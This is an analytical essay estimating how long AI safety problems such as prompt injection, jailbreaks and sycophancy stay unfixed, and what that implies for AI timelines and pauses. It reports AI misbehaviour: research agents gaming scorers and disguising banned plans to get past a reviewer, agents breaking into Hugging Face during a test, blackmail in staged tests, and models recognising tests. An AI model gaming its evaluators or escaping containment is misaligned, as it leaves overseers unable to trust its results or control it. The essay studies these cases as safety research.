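Anyone who publishes the curve for fixes should publish the one for retirements too. Putter and Andersen studied 1,406 leukaemia patients after transplants and found that older patients appeared slightly more likely to be cured for good when the analysis ignored deaths. They were in fact much more likely to die before they could relapse. Similarly, a type of AI product that companies abandon quickly could appear to have especially stubborn problems because few of the products would last long enough to get a fix.

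### Problems that may never get a fix

The invented curve is flat at 37% from year 5 to year 10. It is tempting to conclude that developers will never fix 37% of the problems. A cure model, named after patients who never relapse, makes this idea explicit:

S(t) = π + (1 − π) × S_f(t)

Here π is the share of problems that will never get a fix, and S_f(t) is the survival curve for the rest. If observation has lasted long enough, the height at which the overall survival curve levels off can serve as an estimate of π.

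Yuen and Musta (2026), in *Testing for Sufficient Follow‐Up in Survival Data With a Cure Fraction*, propose treating a study as long enough in practice if only a small share, such as 1%, of the cases that will ever have the event have it after the study ends. They recommend assuming that a study was too short unless there is strong evidence otherwise, because wrongly assuming it was long enough leads to wrong conclusions about the share of cases that never have the event.

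Putter and Andersen doubt that the end of a curve can support such conclusions. They simulated 5,000 cases with a hazard that rose and fell in waves. When they stopped observing between times 2 and 3, during a lull, the curves flattened out and a cure model estimated that 54% to 56% of cases would never have the event. Established tests that predate Yuen and Musta's indicated that the observation period was long enough. When Putter and Andersen followed the same cases until between times 6 and 7, the estimate fell to about 25%, but the true share was zero.

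The test by Yuen and Musta assumes that fixes don't become more frequent again late on. Fixes for AI safety problems could quite plausibly come in waves, which would violate this assumption. For example, a new training method could fix several old problems in one year after a long lull. A long period without fixes is therefore weak evidence that a problem is permanent.

For the ten invented problems, a constant hazard with no permanent problems fits the data about as well as a model in which 20% of problems never get a fix. The two models give similar half-lives, 4.9 and 4.5 years, but very different shares of problems still open after 20 years, 6% and 21%. A careful estimate would therefore report the half-life and the share still open at the oldest age with several problems at risk, and show any longer forecast under more than one value of π.

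### When open problems differ from fixed ones

The Kaplan-Meier estimator assumes that the reason someone stopped observing a problem is unrelated to how soon it would have been fixed. If observation of every problem ends on the same day, an open problem's age depends only on when it started, so the assumption is reasonable as long as problems from different years are about equally hard. It fails if whoever compiles the data stops following problems that look hopeless, or if companies stop answering questions about flaws they can't fix.

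In the invented list, the share of problems still open after five years must be between 20% and 50%, whatever we assume about the open problems. It would be 20% if developers fixed each open problem the day after its last check, and 50% if they never fixed any of them. The estimate of 37% is within this range.

The bounds narrow if the compiler keeps following every problem. Comparing curves for problems that started in different periods also helps, because if the curves differ a lot, a single curve for the whole list mixes unlike problems.

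### Whether old problems get fixed more slowly

The hazard may change as a problem ages. To check, one can divide the time at risk into age bands and calculate a rate for each. If one band covers the first two years and another covers all later years, a problem in the invented list that reached 10 years contributes 2 years to the first band and 8 to the second.

| Age band | Fixes | Years at risk | Fixes per year at risk |
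|---|---|---|---|
| First 2 years | 3 | 17.0 | 0.176 |
| After 2 years | 2 | 18.5 | 0.108 |
| All ages | 5 | 35.5 | 0.141 |

The later rate is about 40% lower. If the hazard were constant, each fix would have had an 18.5/35.5, or 52%, chance of falling in the later band. The chance that two or fewer of the five fixes would fall there is 46%, so the difference could easily be luck. Even a real slowdown would almost certainly go undetected in a list this short.

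Very large lists have the opposite problem, because a significance test on tens of thousands of rows can detect differences too small to matter. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* found some statistically significant differences between the curves of flaws with different severity scores, but the size of the effect was close to zero. An estimate should report both the ratio of the rates and its uncertainty.

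The average hazard can show a real decline with age even if no problem gets harder to fix. Suppose half of all problems have a hazard of 0.5 a year and the other half 0.05, and neither hazard ever changes. The average starts at 0.275. After five years, developers have fixed most of the easy problems, so the average among those left has fallen by two thirds, to 0.093.

Fix times can also depend on the calendar year, if developers get better at fixing problems or put more people on the work. To separate this effect from that of a problem's age, the table has to split the time at risk by both age and calendar period. The numbers in the table are invented.

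| Period | Age under 2 years | Age 2 years or more | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2021 | 8 fixes in 40 years (0.20) | 1 in 10 (0.10) | 9 in 50 (0.18) |
| From 2021 | 9 in 30 (0.30) | 9 in 60 (0.15) | 18 in 90 (0.20) |

In the second period, developers fixed problems of every age 50% faster. The last column hardly changed because the average problem was older, and older problems have lower fix rates.

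Other factors can also affect fix times differently as a problem ages. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that articles kept citing retracted papers without a visible warning for a median of 3.68 years. Editors corrected citations sooner if the paper had received a lot of attention on Twitter before its retraction, but this association weakened over time. The effect of public anger over an AI flaw might fade in a similar way.

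Researchers need to set the age bands before they look at the data. Otherwise, they could easily and unintentionally choose the boundary that produces the largest difference.

### What the age of one open problem says about its future

Sometimes there is no list, only one problem that has been open for a known time. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, derive a formula for this case. If something has not happened in T years, and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it won't happen in the next t years is

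1 / (1 + t/T)

The formula is a version of Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of success on the next trial at (S + 1) / (N + 2) after S successes in N trials. Applying the rule to time requires dividing the time into trials, and the answer depends on the length of each trial. Sevilla and Erdil give the example of a region that has gone ten years without an earthquake. If the decade counts as one trial, the chance of another decade without an earthquake is 2/3. If each year is a trial, the chance is 11/21, or about 52%.

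The solution is to make the trials ever shorter. With T years divided into N trials and no success so far, the chance of failure on the next trial is (N + 1) / (N + 2), on the one after that (N + 2) / (N + 3), and so on. When we multiply these fractions, everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator, so the chance of no success in m further trials is (N + 1) / (N + m + 1). A further t years contain m = N × t/T trials, and as N grows, this chance approaches 1 / (1 + t/T).

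According to this formula, a problem that has been open for T years has an even chance of staying open for another T years. On 12 November 2026, prompt injection had been open for 4.2 years, so its chance of being fixed in the next year would be 1 / 5.2, or 19%. Adversarial images had been open for 12.9 years, so their chance would be 7%. The chance falls with age even if a problem's fix rate never changes, because a long wait is evidence that the rate was low from the start.

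Sevilla and Erdil warn that the formula adds one imaginary success to the record, which rules out very low rates in advance. This makes it too optimistic when the observation period is short and there are good reasons to expect a long wait. They also advise against using it when the forecast covers a much longer period than the observation. The formula assumes that a fix is possible, which David C doubts for prompt injection. It also doesn't allow for picking a problem because it is famous for being old, which affects T.

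They recommend using other information where it exists, and a list of similar problems provides some. If S successes occurred in an observation period whose length was fixed in advance, their formula becomes (1 + t/T)^−(S+1). If we assume that all ten problems on the invented list share one unknown rate, T is 35.5 years at risk and S is 5. Each open problem then has a 45% chance of staying open for five more years.

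Applied to single problems, the simple formula gives 23% for the problem aged 1.5 years and 67% for the one aged 10. Each of these estimates leaves out the data on the other nine problems, while the shared-rate version uses all ten but doesn't account for differences between them. A sensible forecast for a particular problem will usually lie between the two.

### Running the numbers on the eleven real cases

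The same arithmetic works on the eleven real cases, but the result is only illustrative because the list was hand-picked. The list also lacks the entry dates needed to correct for late entry.

| Problem | Lenient: years observed | Lenient outcome | Strict: years observed, all open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist photo labels | 0.01 | Fixed | 11.4 |
| Glitch tokens | 0.02 | Fixed | 3.8 |
| Blackmail in staged tests | 0.4 | Fixed | 1.5 |
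| Emergent misalignment | 0.7 | Fixed | 1.7 |
| Toxic continuations | 1.3 | Fixed | 6.2 |
| Verbatim leakage | 1.8 | Fixed | 5.9 |
| Prompt injection | 1.9 | Fixed | 4.2 |
| Jailbreaks | 2.5 | Fixed | 3.9 |
| Sycophancy | 2.7 | Fixed | 3.9 |
| Reward hacking | 8.4 | Fixed | 9.9 |
| Adversarial images | 12.9 | Open | 12.9 |
| Total | 32.6 | 10 fixed | 65.3 |

At the lenient end, only one problem is still open, and it has been observed the longest, so no problem drops out before the last fix. The Kaplan-Meier curve after k fixes is therefore (11 − k) / 11. It is 6/11 (55%) after the fifth fix and 5/11 (45%) after the sixth, so the median is the sixth fix time, 1.8 years. That fix is GitHub's filter for Copilot, which existed by October 2022 but may be older, so the median could be as low as 1.3 years.

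The constant-hazard estimate is 10 / 32.6 = 0.307 fixes a year, which gives a half-life of 2.3 years, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 4.7 years. This interval accounts only for chance variation in the number of fixes, not for the hand-picking, which could matter more.

Changing a single start date can also shift the estimate. If we dated reward hacking from the complaints about Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 instead of the boat race in 2016, its lenient fix time would be three months. The half-life would then fall from 2.3 to 1.7 years and the median from 1.8 to 1.3 years.

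The fix rate seems to fall as problems age. Developers shipped seven remedies in the 14.1 years at risk before age two, a rate of 0.50 a year, and three in the 18.5 years at risk after it, a rate of 0.16. If the rate were constant, the chance of so few late fixes would be about 8%. Moving the boundary to three years would lower that chance to about 2%, making the evidence look much stronger even though the eleven problems are the same. Most of the time at risk after age two comes from reward hacking and adversarial images, so the apparent decline depends mainly on those two problems.

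Under the strict end, there are no fixes, so the Kaplan-Meier curve stays at 100% and has no median. The constant-hazard estimate is 0 / 65.3 = 0, which would mean an infinite half-life. We can still estimate a lower limit for the half-life. If the true rate were 0.046 a year, we would expect three fixes in 65.3 years, and the chance of seeing none would be 5%. Higher rates would make seeing none even less likely, so the half-life is probably at least 0.693 / 0.046, or about 15 years.

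That limit is probably too high, because remedies released in the past year cannot have met the 12-month rule yet. If observation ended a year earlier, the time at risk would be 54.3 years and the limit about 12.6 years. Some of the problems may also have gone unchecked. The last public check of the photo labels, for example, was in May 2023, so a cautious coder would stop counting that problem's time at risk then.

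Reclassifying one case would change the estimates again. If outside testers confirmed that Anthropic's fix for blackmail had worked since October 2025, the strict record would have one fix in 64.2 years. The estimated half-life would be 44 years, with a 95% interval from 8 to about 1,800 years, while the Kaplan-Meier curve would drop only to 91%.

The strict record also allows a rough test of the single-problem formula. Nine of the eleven problems already existed in November 2024. Applied to each of them separately, the formula predicted about two strict fixes over the following year and gave a 9% chance of none, but there were none. This is weak evidence that the formula is too optimistic for problems like these. It is weaker still because the problems were hand-picked, and a list of famous unsolved problems would tend to show no fixes anyway.

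## What measured fix times imply for AI timelines

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI systems will reach some level of ability, such as doing most AI research themselves. One can compare fix times with a timeline by treating the forecast date as a deadline and estimating how likely developers are to have a fix before then.

### The chance of a fix before a deadline

If the hazard is constant, the chance that a problem gets a fix within t years of its first documentation is

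1 − e^(−λt)

where λ is the number of fixes per year at risk. The table uses 0.141, the rate from the ten invented problems, and the two ends of its 95% interval.

| First documentation before the deadline | Low rate (0.046) | Central rate (0.141) | High rate (0.329) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4% | 13% | 28% |
| 3 years | 13% | 34% | 63% |
| 5 years | 20% | 51% | 81% |
| 10 years | 37% | 76% | 96% |

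The eleven real cases give a similar spread. The lenient end dates imply 0.307 fixes a year and a 60% chance of a fix within three years. The strict record contains no fixes, and the upper limit on its fix rate, about 0.046 a year, implies at most a 13% chance over the same three years. The forecast therefore depends much more on the definition of a fix than on a couple of extra years.

For a problem documented three years before the original deadline, a two-year delay raises the central estimate of the chance of a fix in time from 34% to 51%. At the low rate, the chance rises from 13% to 20%. The gain is largest, about 19 percentage points, when the fix rate is near 0.26 a year. Two more years make little difference at much lower rates, or at much higher rates, where most problems would have been fixed anyway.

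Fixing several problems by a deadline is much less likely than fixing one. If five independent problems are all three years old at the deadline, the chance that all five have fixes is 0.34⁵, or about 0.5%. Two more years raise it to only 3%.

### Whether every problem needs a fix

At the central rate, there is an 88% chance that at least one of the five problems has a fix after three years, and a 23% chance that at least three do. Some problems can stay open without much danger, so anyone using these numbers should first identify which ones would matter at the deadline. A model that sabotages safety research could undermine the work on every other problem, while one that sometimes continues a sentence rudely is merely unpleasant.

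Containment can also substitute for a fix. Suppose, as an invented example, that limits on the system's actions have an independent 80% chance of preventing serious harm from each problem still open. Each problem then has an 87% chance of being fixed or contained. The chance that all five are fixed or contained is about 50%, compared with a 0.5% chance that all five are fixed.

That example may be too optimistic, because one escape from a closed test environment can defeat the containment of all five problems. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the testing organisation METR, says it is hard to build a box that is secure against something much smarter than its builders. The article appeared the week after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a safety test.

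The problems are not independent either. If one remedy would fix all five, the chance of fixing all five is the same as the chance of fixing one, 34%. Even without a common remedy, the problems may share a fix rate that nobody knows exactly. Averaging over that uncertainty with Sevilla and Erdil's formula raises the chance of fixing all five from 0.5% to 1.8%. Remedies can also conflict, as when training on human feedback reduced toxic text but probably increased sycophancy.

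### Automated research on alignment failures

The calculation assumes that past fix rates will continue. The most direct evidence that they may rise comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). In an Anthropic research programme, they had AI agents look for fixes for ten problems, including sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection and reward hacking.

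For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a shared literature survey, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. A second AI model checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on test questions. The agent then had about 30 minutes on one GPU to train a small open model, and a separate program scored the result.

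The score measured how much the method had closed the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result. Each problem had three to five tests, and Chen and colleagues combined them with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero if at least one test showed no improvement. They rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's ability in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

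The agents found improvements for all ten problems. The improvements carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. They also mostly carried over to Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans closed 20%. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

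The comparison is biased towards the agents. They could try a method, see its score and try again, whereas the humans submitted one idea without testing it. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so some of its lead is luck. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero, which made the humans easier to beat. On the other four, the agents needed 8.6 hours to beat the humans.

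The bigger limitation for fix times is that the study covers only one stage, the 6.4 hours taken to find a candidate remedy for a problem that people had already documented and built tests for. That figure excludes the time needed to test the remedy against attackers who know the defence, release it in a product and confirm that it lasts the required 12 months. The jailbreak tests, for instance, used three fixed kinds of attack. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks, which a commercial model would normally go through.

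The agents also relied heavily on existing work. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on a 2023 paper. This suggests that automation will shorten fix times most for problems that already have a promising kind of remedy. The title of Chen and colleagues' blog version of the study claims that automated researchers can "reliably" mitigate alignment failures. The paper's title limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, which fits the evidence better.

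A smaller experiment came closer to a real product. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. It tested over 50 solutions, and the best used only about 2,400 training examples. The resulting model scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten problems, against 72% for the released model. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for this audit, which did not measure problems outside the ten. Chen and colleagues also had to make the agent work on all ten together, because reducing one failure can worsen another.

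Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Other agents copied the format of a test into the training data or disguised a banned plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the flagged methods became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. If a more determined agent fooled its evaluators, the recorded fix time would be short even though the problem remained.

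Two earlier projects also suggest this. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak with little human help. Anthropic reported that its agents had outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Unlike the ten failures, that is an open research question, so agents may be useful for more than refining known remedies. Anthropic also found that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents, which is a reason to check such work closely.

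### AI proofs of old mathematical problems

Mathematics had the longest measured lags, and AI has begun to solve some of its long-open problems. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* covers a website where the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects questions posed by Paul Erdős. In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved one of the best known, a 1946 conjecture about distances between points on a plane, after a lag of 80 years. The mathematician Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper on the disproof to a leading journal without hesitation.

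The same month, a team at Google DeepMind reported that an AI agent had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, for a few hundred dollars each. At the 117-year half-life that Bergal reports for mathematical conjectures, about two problems a year would be solved from a list of that size, so this one project produced more than four years' worth of solutions.

That comparison exaggerates the change, because the Erdős problems were never as hard to settle as the famous conjectures on Wikipedia. From January 2024 to August 2025, before AI solved many of them, 111 problems on Bloom's site went from open to solved, and the site listed almost 1,000 by the end of that period. Some of the 111 had been solved earlier, and someone had rediscovered the solution. Even so, Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, has stopped trying because he sees no point now that AI can solve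 them.

These mathematics problems suit AI unusually well. Most come from areas that language models handle better than other parts of mathematics, and they range from easy to very hard, so a new model will usually find some within reach. Bloom had already cleared up ambiguous wording, and software can check some proofs line by line. It is seldom as clear when an AI safety problem has been solved, since a defence that passes every test today may fail against next year's attacks.

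Checking has become a bottleneck even in mathematics. Bloom describes papers of 100 to 200 pages whose proofs AI wrote and checked, and which no human has read or will read. On Christmas Day 2025 two enthusiasts announced an AI solution to a problem thought to be open, and within hours someone pointed out that Erdős had settled it in 1977. In January 2026 a Google DeepMind team that examined 700 supposedly open problems solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. Lists of open AI safety problems may likewise include some already solved in little-read papers.

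### Software fix times under a flood of reports

Evidence from software is a reason to expect fix times to stay the same. The median time from report to fix held steady in 2026 while the number of published vulnerabilities more than doubled, and AI that could write patches had not yet shortened the whole process.

Lbath and colleagues suggest that finding flaws may no longer be what limits defenders. Three companies that ran AI on their own code shipped many times more fixes than before, while outside maintainers left most of the flaws reported to them in bulk unfixed. Installing the fixes can take longer still. Lbath and colleagues cite a finding that organisations had fully dealt with only 26% of the flaws known to be under attack in 2025.

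A company that trains and hosts its own AI model resembles the three fast companies, since it can apply a remedy without asking anyone. Firms that build products on someone else's model, or run a downloaded one, are more like the outside maintainers. AI may therefore shorten the time to a first deployable mitigation much more than the time to adoption.

### Problems that appear only in stronger systems

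Fix times could also become longer. Chen and colleagues expect some failures to be new in the most capable models, or too minor in weaker ones for anyone to have built a test. Automated researchers would then have no score to improve. Other failures may appear only when an agent works on a task for days, so each experiment would take days instead of half an hour. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will keep improving but fall behind capability, where feedback is easier to get.

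Testers also have trouble documenting problems early. Some told Axios that companies now give them days instead of weeks to study a model before release. Several testers often share one connection with a usage limit. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp tests models, was asked for a harder cybersecurity test based on unpublished software flaws, and estimated that each flaw could cost $50,000 to $100,000. Models also increasingly recognise tests, so a weakness may stay hidden until the model is in use.

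The later people document a problem, the less time they have to fix it before a deadline. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that AI would take 18 months at full speed to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at nearly all mental work. At the central rate of 0.141 a year, a problem first documented at the start of that period would have a 19% chance of being fixed by the end.

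In the economist Li Gan's model of this scenario, the second half of the progress takes only the last three months. A problem that first appeared at the halfway point would have a 3% chance of being fixed in that time. For a 50% chance, fixes would have to come about 20 times as fast.

### Counting effort instead of years

All of these figures are in calendar years, which don't account for changes in the number of researchers. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026), a LessWrong post, instead measures progress in person-years, the work one person does in a year. It estimates the total work on AI safety since 2001 at 3,600 to 27,000 person-years. The range is wide because it combines several estimates made by AI models, some of which don't overlap.

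| Undertaking | Estimated effort | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Making steam engines safe | 15,000 to 30,000 person-years | About 200 years |
| Rocketry up to the end of the Apollo programme | 3.3 to 3.7 million person-years | 69 years |
| P versus NP, a famous open question about computation, still unsolved | 3,000 to 6,000 person-years so far | 55 years so far |

The table shows that calendar time is a poor measure of the amount of work. Rocketry took about a third as long as steam engine safety but more than a hundred times the effort.

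The post gives gut-feeling estimates that alignment is about 10% done, or 20% if one leaves out laborious detail that AI might do later. The field has been growing by about 20% a year. At that rate, the total work done would be about two and a half times as large in five years, bringing alignment to 25% or 50%. If growth rose to 50% a year, the total would quadruple, bringing alignment to 40% or 80%. The post concludes that the work is unlikely to be finished in time.

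The deadline calculation can also account for growth in the number of researchers. Suppose the rate of fixes is 0.141 a year today and rises in proportion to the number of researchers. If that number grows by 20% a year, the chance that a problem is fixed within three years rises from 34% to 43%. With 50% annual growth, it rises to 56%. This may overstate the benefit, because new researchers need training and supervision from experienced ones.

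Adding people doesn't speed up every kind of work. The post's example is P versus NP, which may need a new idea that few people are qualified to look for, so a larger budget would not help much. According to the post, alignment is probably not like this, since safety in most fields comes from adding many layers of precautions, but the possibility can't be ruled out.

Other steps have to happen in order. Researchers cannot test a remedy on the next model until that model exists, or study how attackers respond until the remedy is in use. Suppose a fix takes 30 months, of which 20 are research that people can divide among themselves and 10 are steps that must happen in order. Doubling the number of researchers cuts the total to 20 months, and multiplying it by ten cuts it to 12. No number of people or AI agents can cut it below 10, so a search that takes 6.4 hours does not imply a fix time of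 hours.

The post's best example of speed is emergent misalignment, which it describes as practically solved within four months. By then several teams had explained the cause and found a remedy that worked in the lab, which is useful evidence about research speed. But the first shipped remedy took nine months and still hasn't been independently tested, so four months shouldn't count as the fix time.

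### Claims about how much time is left

In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that if scaling laws hold for only another year or two, the result will probably be a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". (Scaling laws are the observed pattern that AI systems improve predictably with more computing power.) At the central rate, a problem documented today has a 13% chance of being fixed within one year and a 25% chance within two.

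In September Amodei argued that slowing capability gains could allow an extra year or two for alignment, testing and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). If the extra time matched the original forecast of one to two years, there would be two to four years in total. The chance of a fix would then rise substantially, to between 25% and 43%, but most problems would still be open.

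A measured fix rate could be too pessimistic, since Amodei also argues that current models make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. If AI quadrupled the fix rate, a problem would have an 82% chance of being fixed within three years. Five independent problems would still have only a 36% chance of all being fixed within that time.

### Two models that put a number on safety research

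Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a government can cap the monthly risk that people permanently lose control of AI and also limit how far its leading AI company falls behind schedule. In the model, a company divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger models, and safety research. The result depends on the yield of safety research, the share of later danger that a month of work removes.

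Gan writes that nobody has measured this yield, and estimates it from the AI Futures Project's judgements that full-speed development carries a 75% chance of catastrophe and that a regime of outside risk assessments would cut that chance to about 40%. Gan treats the regime as a 12-month pause before further development, during which safety research continues at its usual level.

A probability P corresponds to a total danger of −ln(1 − P), which is 1.386 for 75% and 0.511 for 40%. The pause itself adds 0.018, so the danger after it has to fall from 1.386 to 0.493, 36% of its original level. If safety research removes the same share of the danger each month, it would have to remove 8.3% a month, which halves the danger about every eight months.

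In Gan's scenario, the strongest model without any protection is about 57 times as dangerous as the proposed cap allows. Safety research would have to halve the danger almost six times, which takes at least 17 of the 30 months in the schedule even with all computing power devoted to it. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both the cap and the schedule.

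That threshold is close enough to the assumed value that a different judgement would matter. If the regime left a 60% risk of catastrophe instead of 40%, Gan's equation would give a yield of about 3.6% a month. This is 43% of the original value, so the two promises would no longer be compatible. Gan presents the original numbers as consequences of the AI Futures Project's judgements, not as estimates.

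*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies the same yield to a pause agreed between two rival countries. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats could catch up faster as time passes. In the main example, cooperation can last 18.9 months, or 25.5 months if both sides carry out verified safety research, and 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much.

At the central fix rate, a problem that is open when the pause begins has a 20% chance of being fixed within 18.9 months and a 31% chance within 31.8 months. The paper also discusses Plan A, a proposal by members of the AI Futures Project for the United States and China to pause from 2035 to 2040. Five years is about one half-life at the central rate, so roughly half of the open problems would be fixed during that pause. If 8.3% of the danger were instead removed every month, less than 1% of it would remain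 after five years. Whether five years is generous or barely adequate therefore depends on which rate is closer to the truth.

### How measured lags could replace the judgement

Measured fix times could help estimate the yield. Suppose the danger is the sum of contributions from separate problems, and each fix removes a share r of one problem's contribution. If developers fix λ problems a year, the danger falls by about λ × r a year. The table assumes that no new problems appear and that every fix is complete, so r is 1.

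| Fix rate | Fixes per year at risk | Half-life | Danger removed per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten invented problems | 0.141 | 4.9 years | 1.2% |
| Eleven real cases, lenient end dates | 0.307 | 2.3 years | 2.5% |
| Rate that matches Gan's yield | 1.03 | 8 months | 8.3% |

Gan's yield would require developers to fix problems completely, and more than three times as fast as they shipped first remedies in the eleven cases. The lenient rate is about 30% of what the model assumes, well below the 57% required for the two promises.

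This doesn't show that Gan's yield is too high, because the past cases come mostly from human researchers, whereas the companies in the model already have AI that can do all their software engineering. Automation might triple the rate. With this comparison, researchers can investigate how productive safety research will be by measuring whether fixes take a third as long with AI help.

Fix times don't show how much each problem contributes to the danger. Someone still has to judge that, and a single catastrophic weakness could outweigh a hundred minor ones. A usable rate also needs a better list of problems than the eleven hand-picked cases. New problems would add to the danger while developers fixed old ones. The yield may fall over time if developers fix the easy problems first, though Gan's main scenario keeps it constant.

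A better measure of fix times would record how many people and how much computing power went into each fix. Comparing problems that received different amounts of effort could then test Gan's assumption that doubling the computing power for safety research less than doubles its results. Chen and colleagues already have suitable data for one stage, because they recorded how scores improved with each method the agents tried.

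### Optimists and pessimists about alignment

Some researchers think the important problems will be solved in time. Transformer reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he expected current methods to be enough and saw no point in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress in alignment research.

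Their strongest argument is that language models gain a good understanding of human values from their training text, so researchers don't have to specify those values by hand. Models have also improved gradually. Garriga-Alonso argues that developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from each mistake, because no single new model will be so far ahead that it can take over. If he is right, people will document most problems in weak systems, long before the problems become dangerous. The first row of the deadline table would then matter much less than the last.

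The optimists can also point out that the calculation counts a problem as open until it is completely fixed, even though ordinary improvement may already have removed much of its danger. For example, prompt injection still counts as open, although common attacks now succeed much less often.

The pessimists accept much of this progress but doubt that it carries over to AI that is smarter than people. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for flaws in its alignment work, says overseeing such systems will be the crucial problem, and nobody has yet seen how well current methods would work on them. Ryan Greenblatt expects many of those methods to stop working once models are far beyond human ability. Containment may fail at the same point. The LessWrong post, which is fairly hopeful about alignment in general, compares controlling a superintelligence to securing a bicycle with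 a lock that anyone can cut.

Others think the problems are solvable but that companies won't do enough to solve them. Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, believes safe AI is possible but says companies would have to make their systems millions of times safer to reach the standards people expect of nuclear reactors. He doesn't expect them to do this without regulation. Greenblatt has written that international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%. In both views, the fix rate depends partly on political choices, so a rate measured under today's incentives would not show what a serious effort could achieve.

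Optimists and pessimists disagree most about when the worst problems will first appear. If early versions show up in today's models, fixing problems faster or having an extra year or two would help a lot. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others have long feared that the first clear demonstration of the worst problem would itself be the catastrophe. In that case even the shortest fix time would be too long, and developers would need a remedy before anyone had been able to document the problem.
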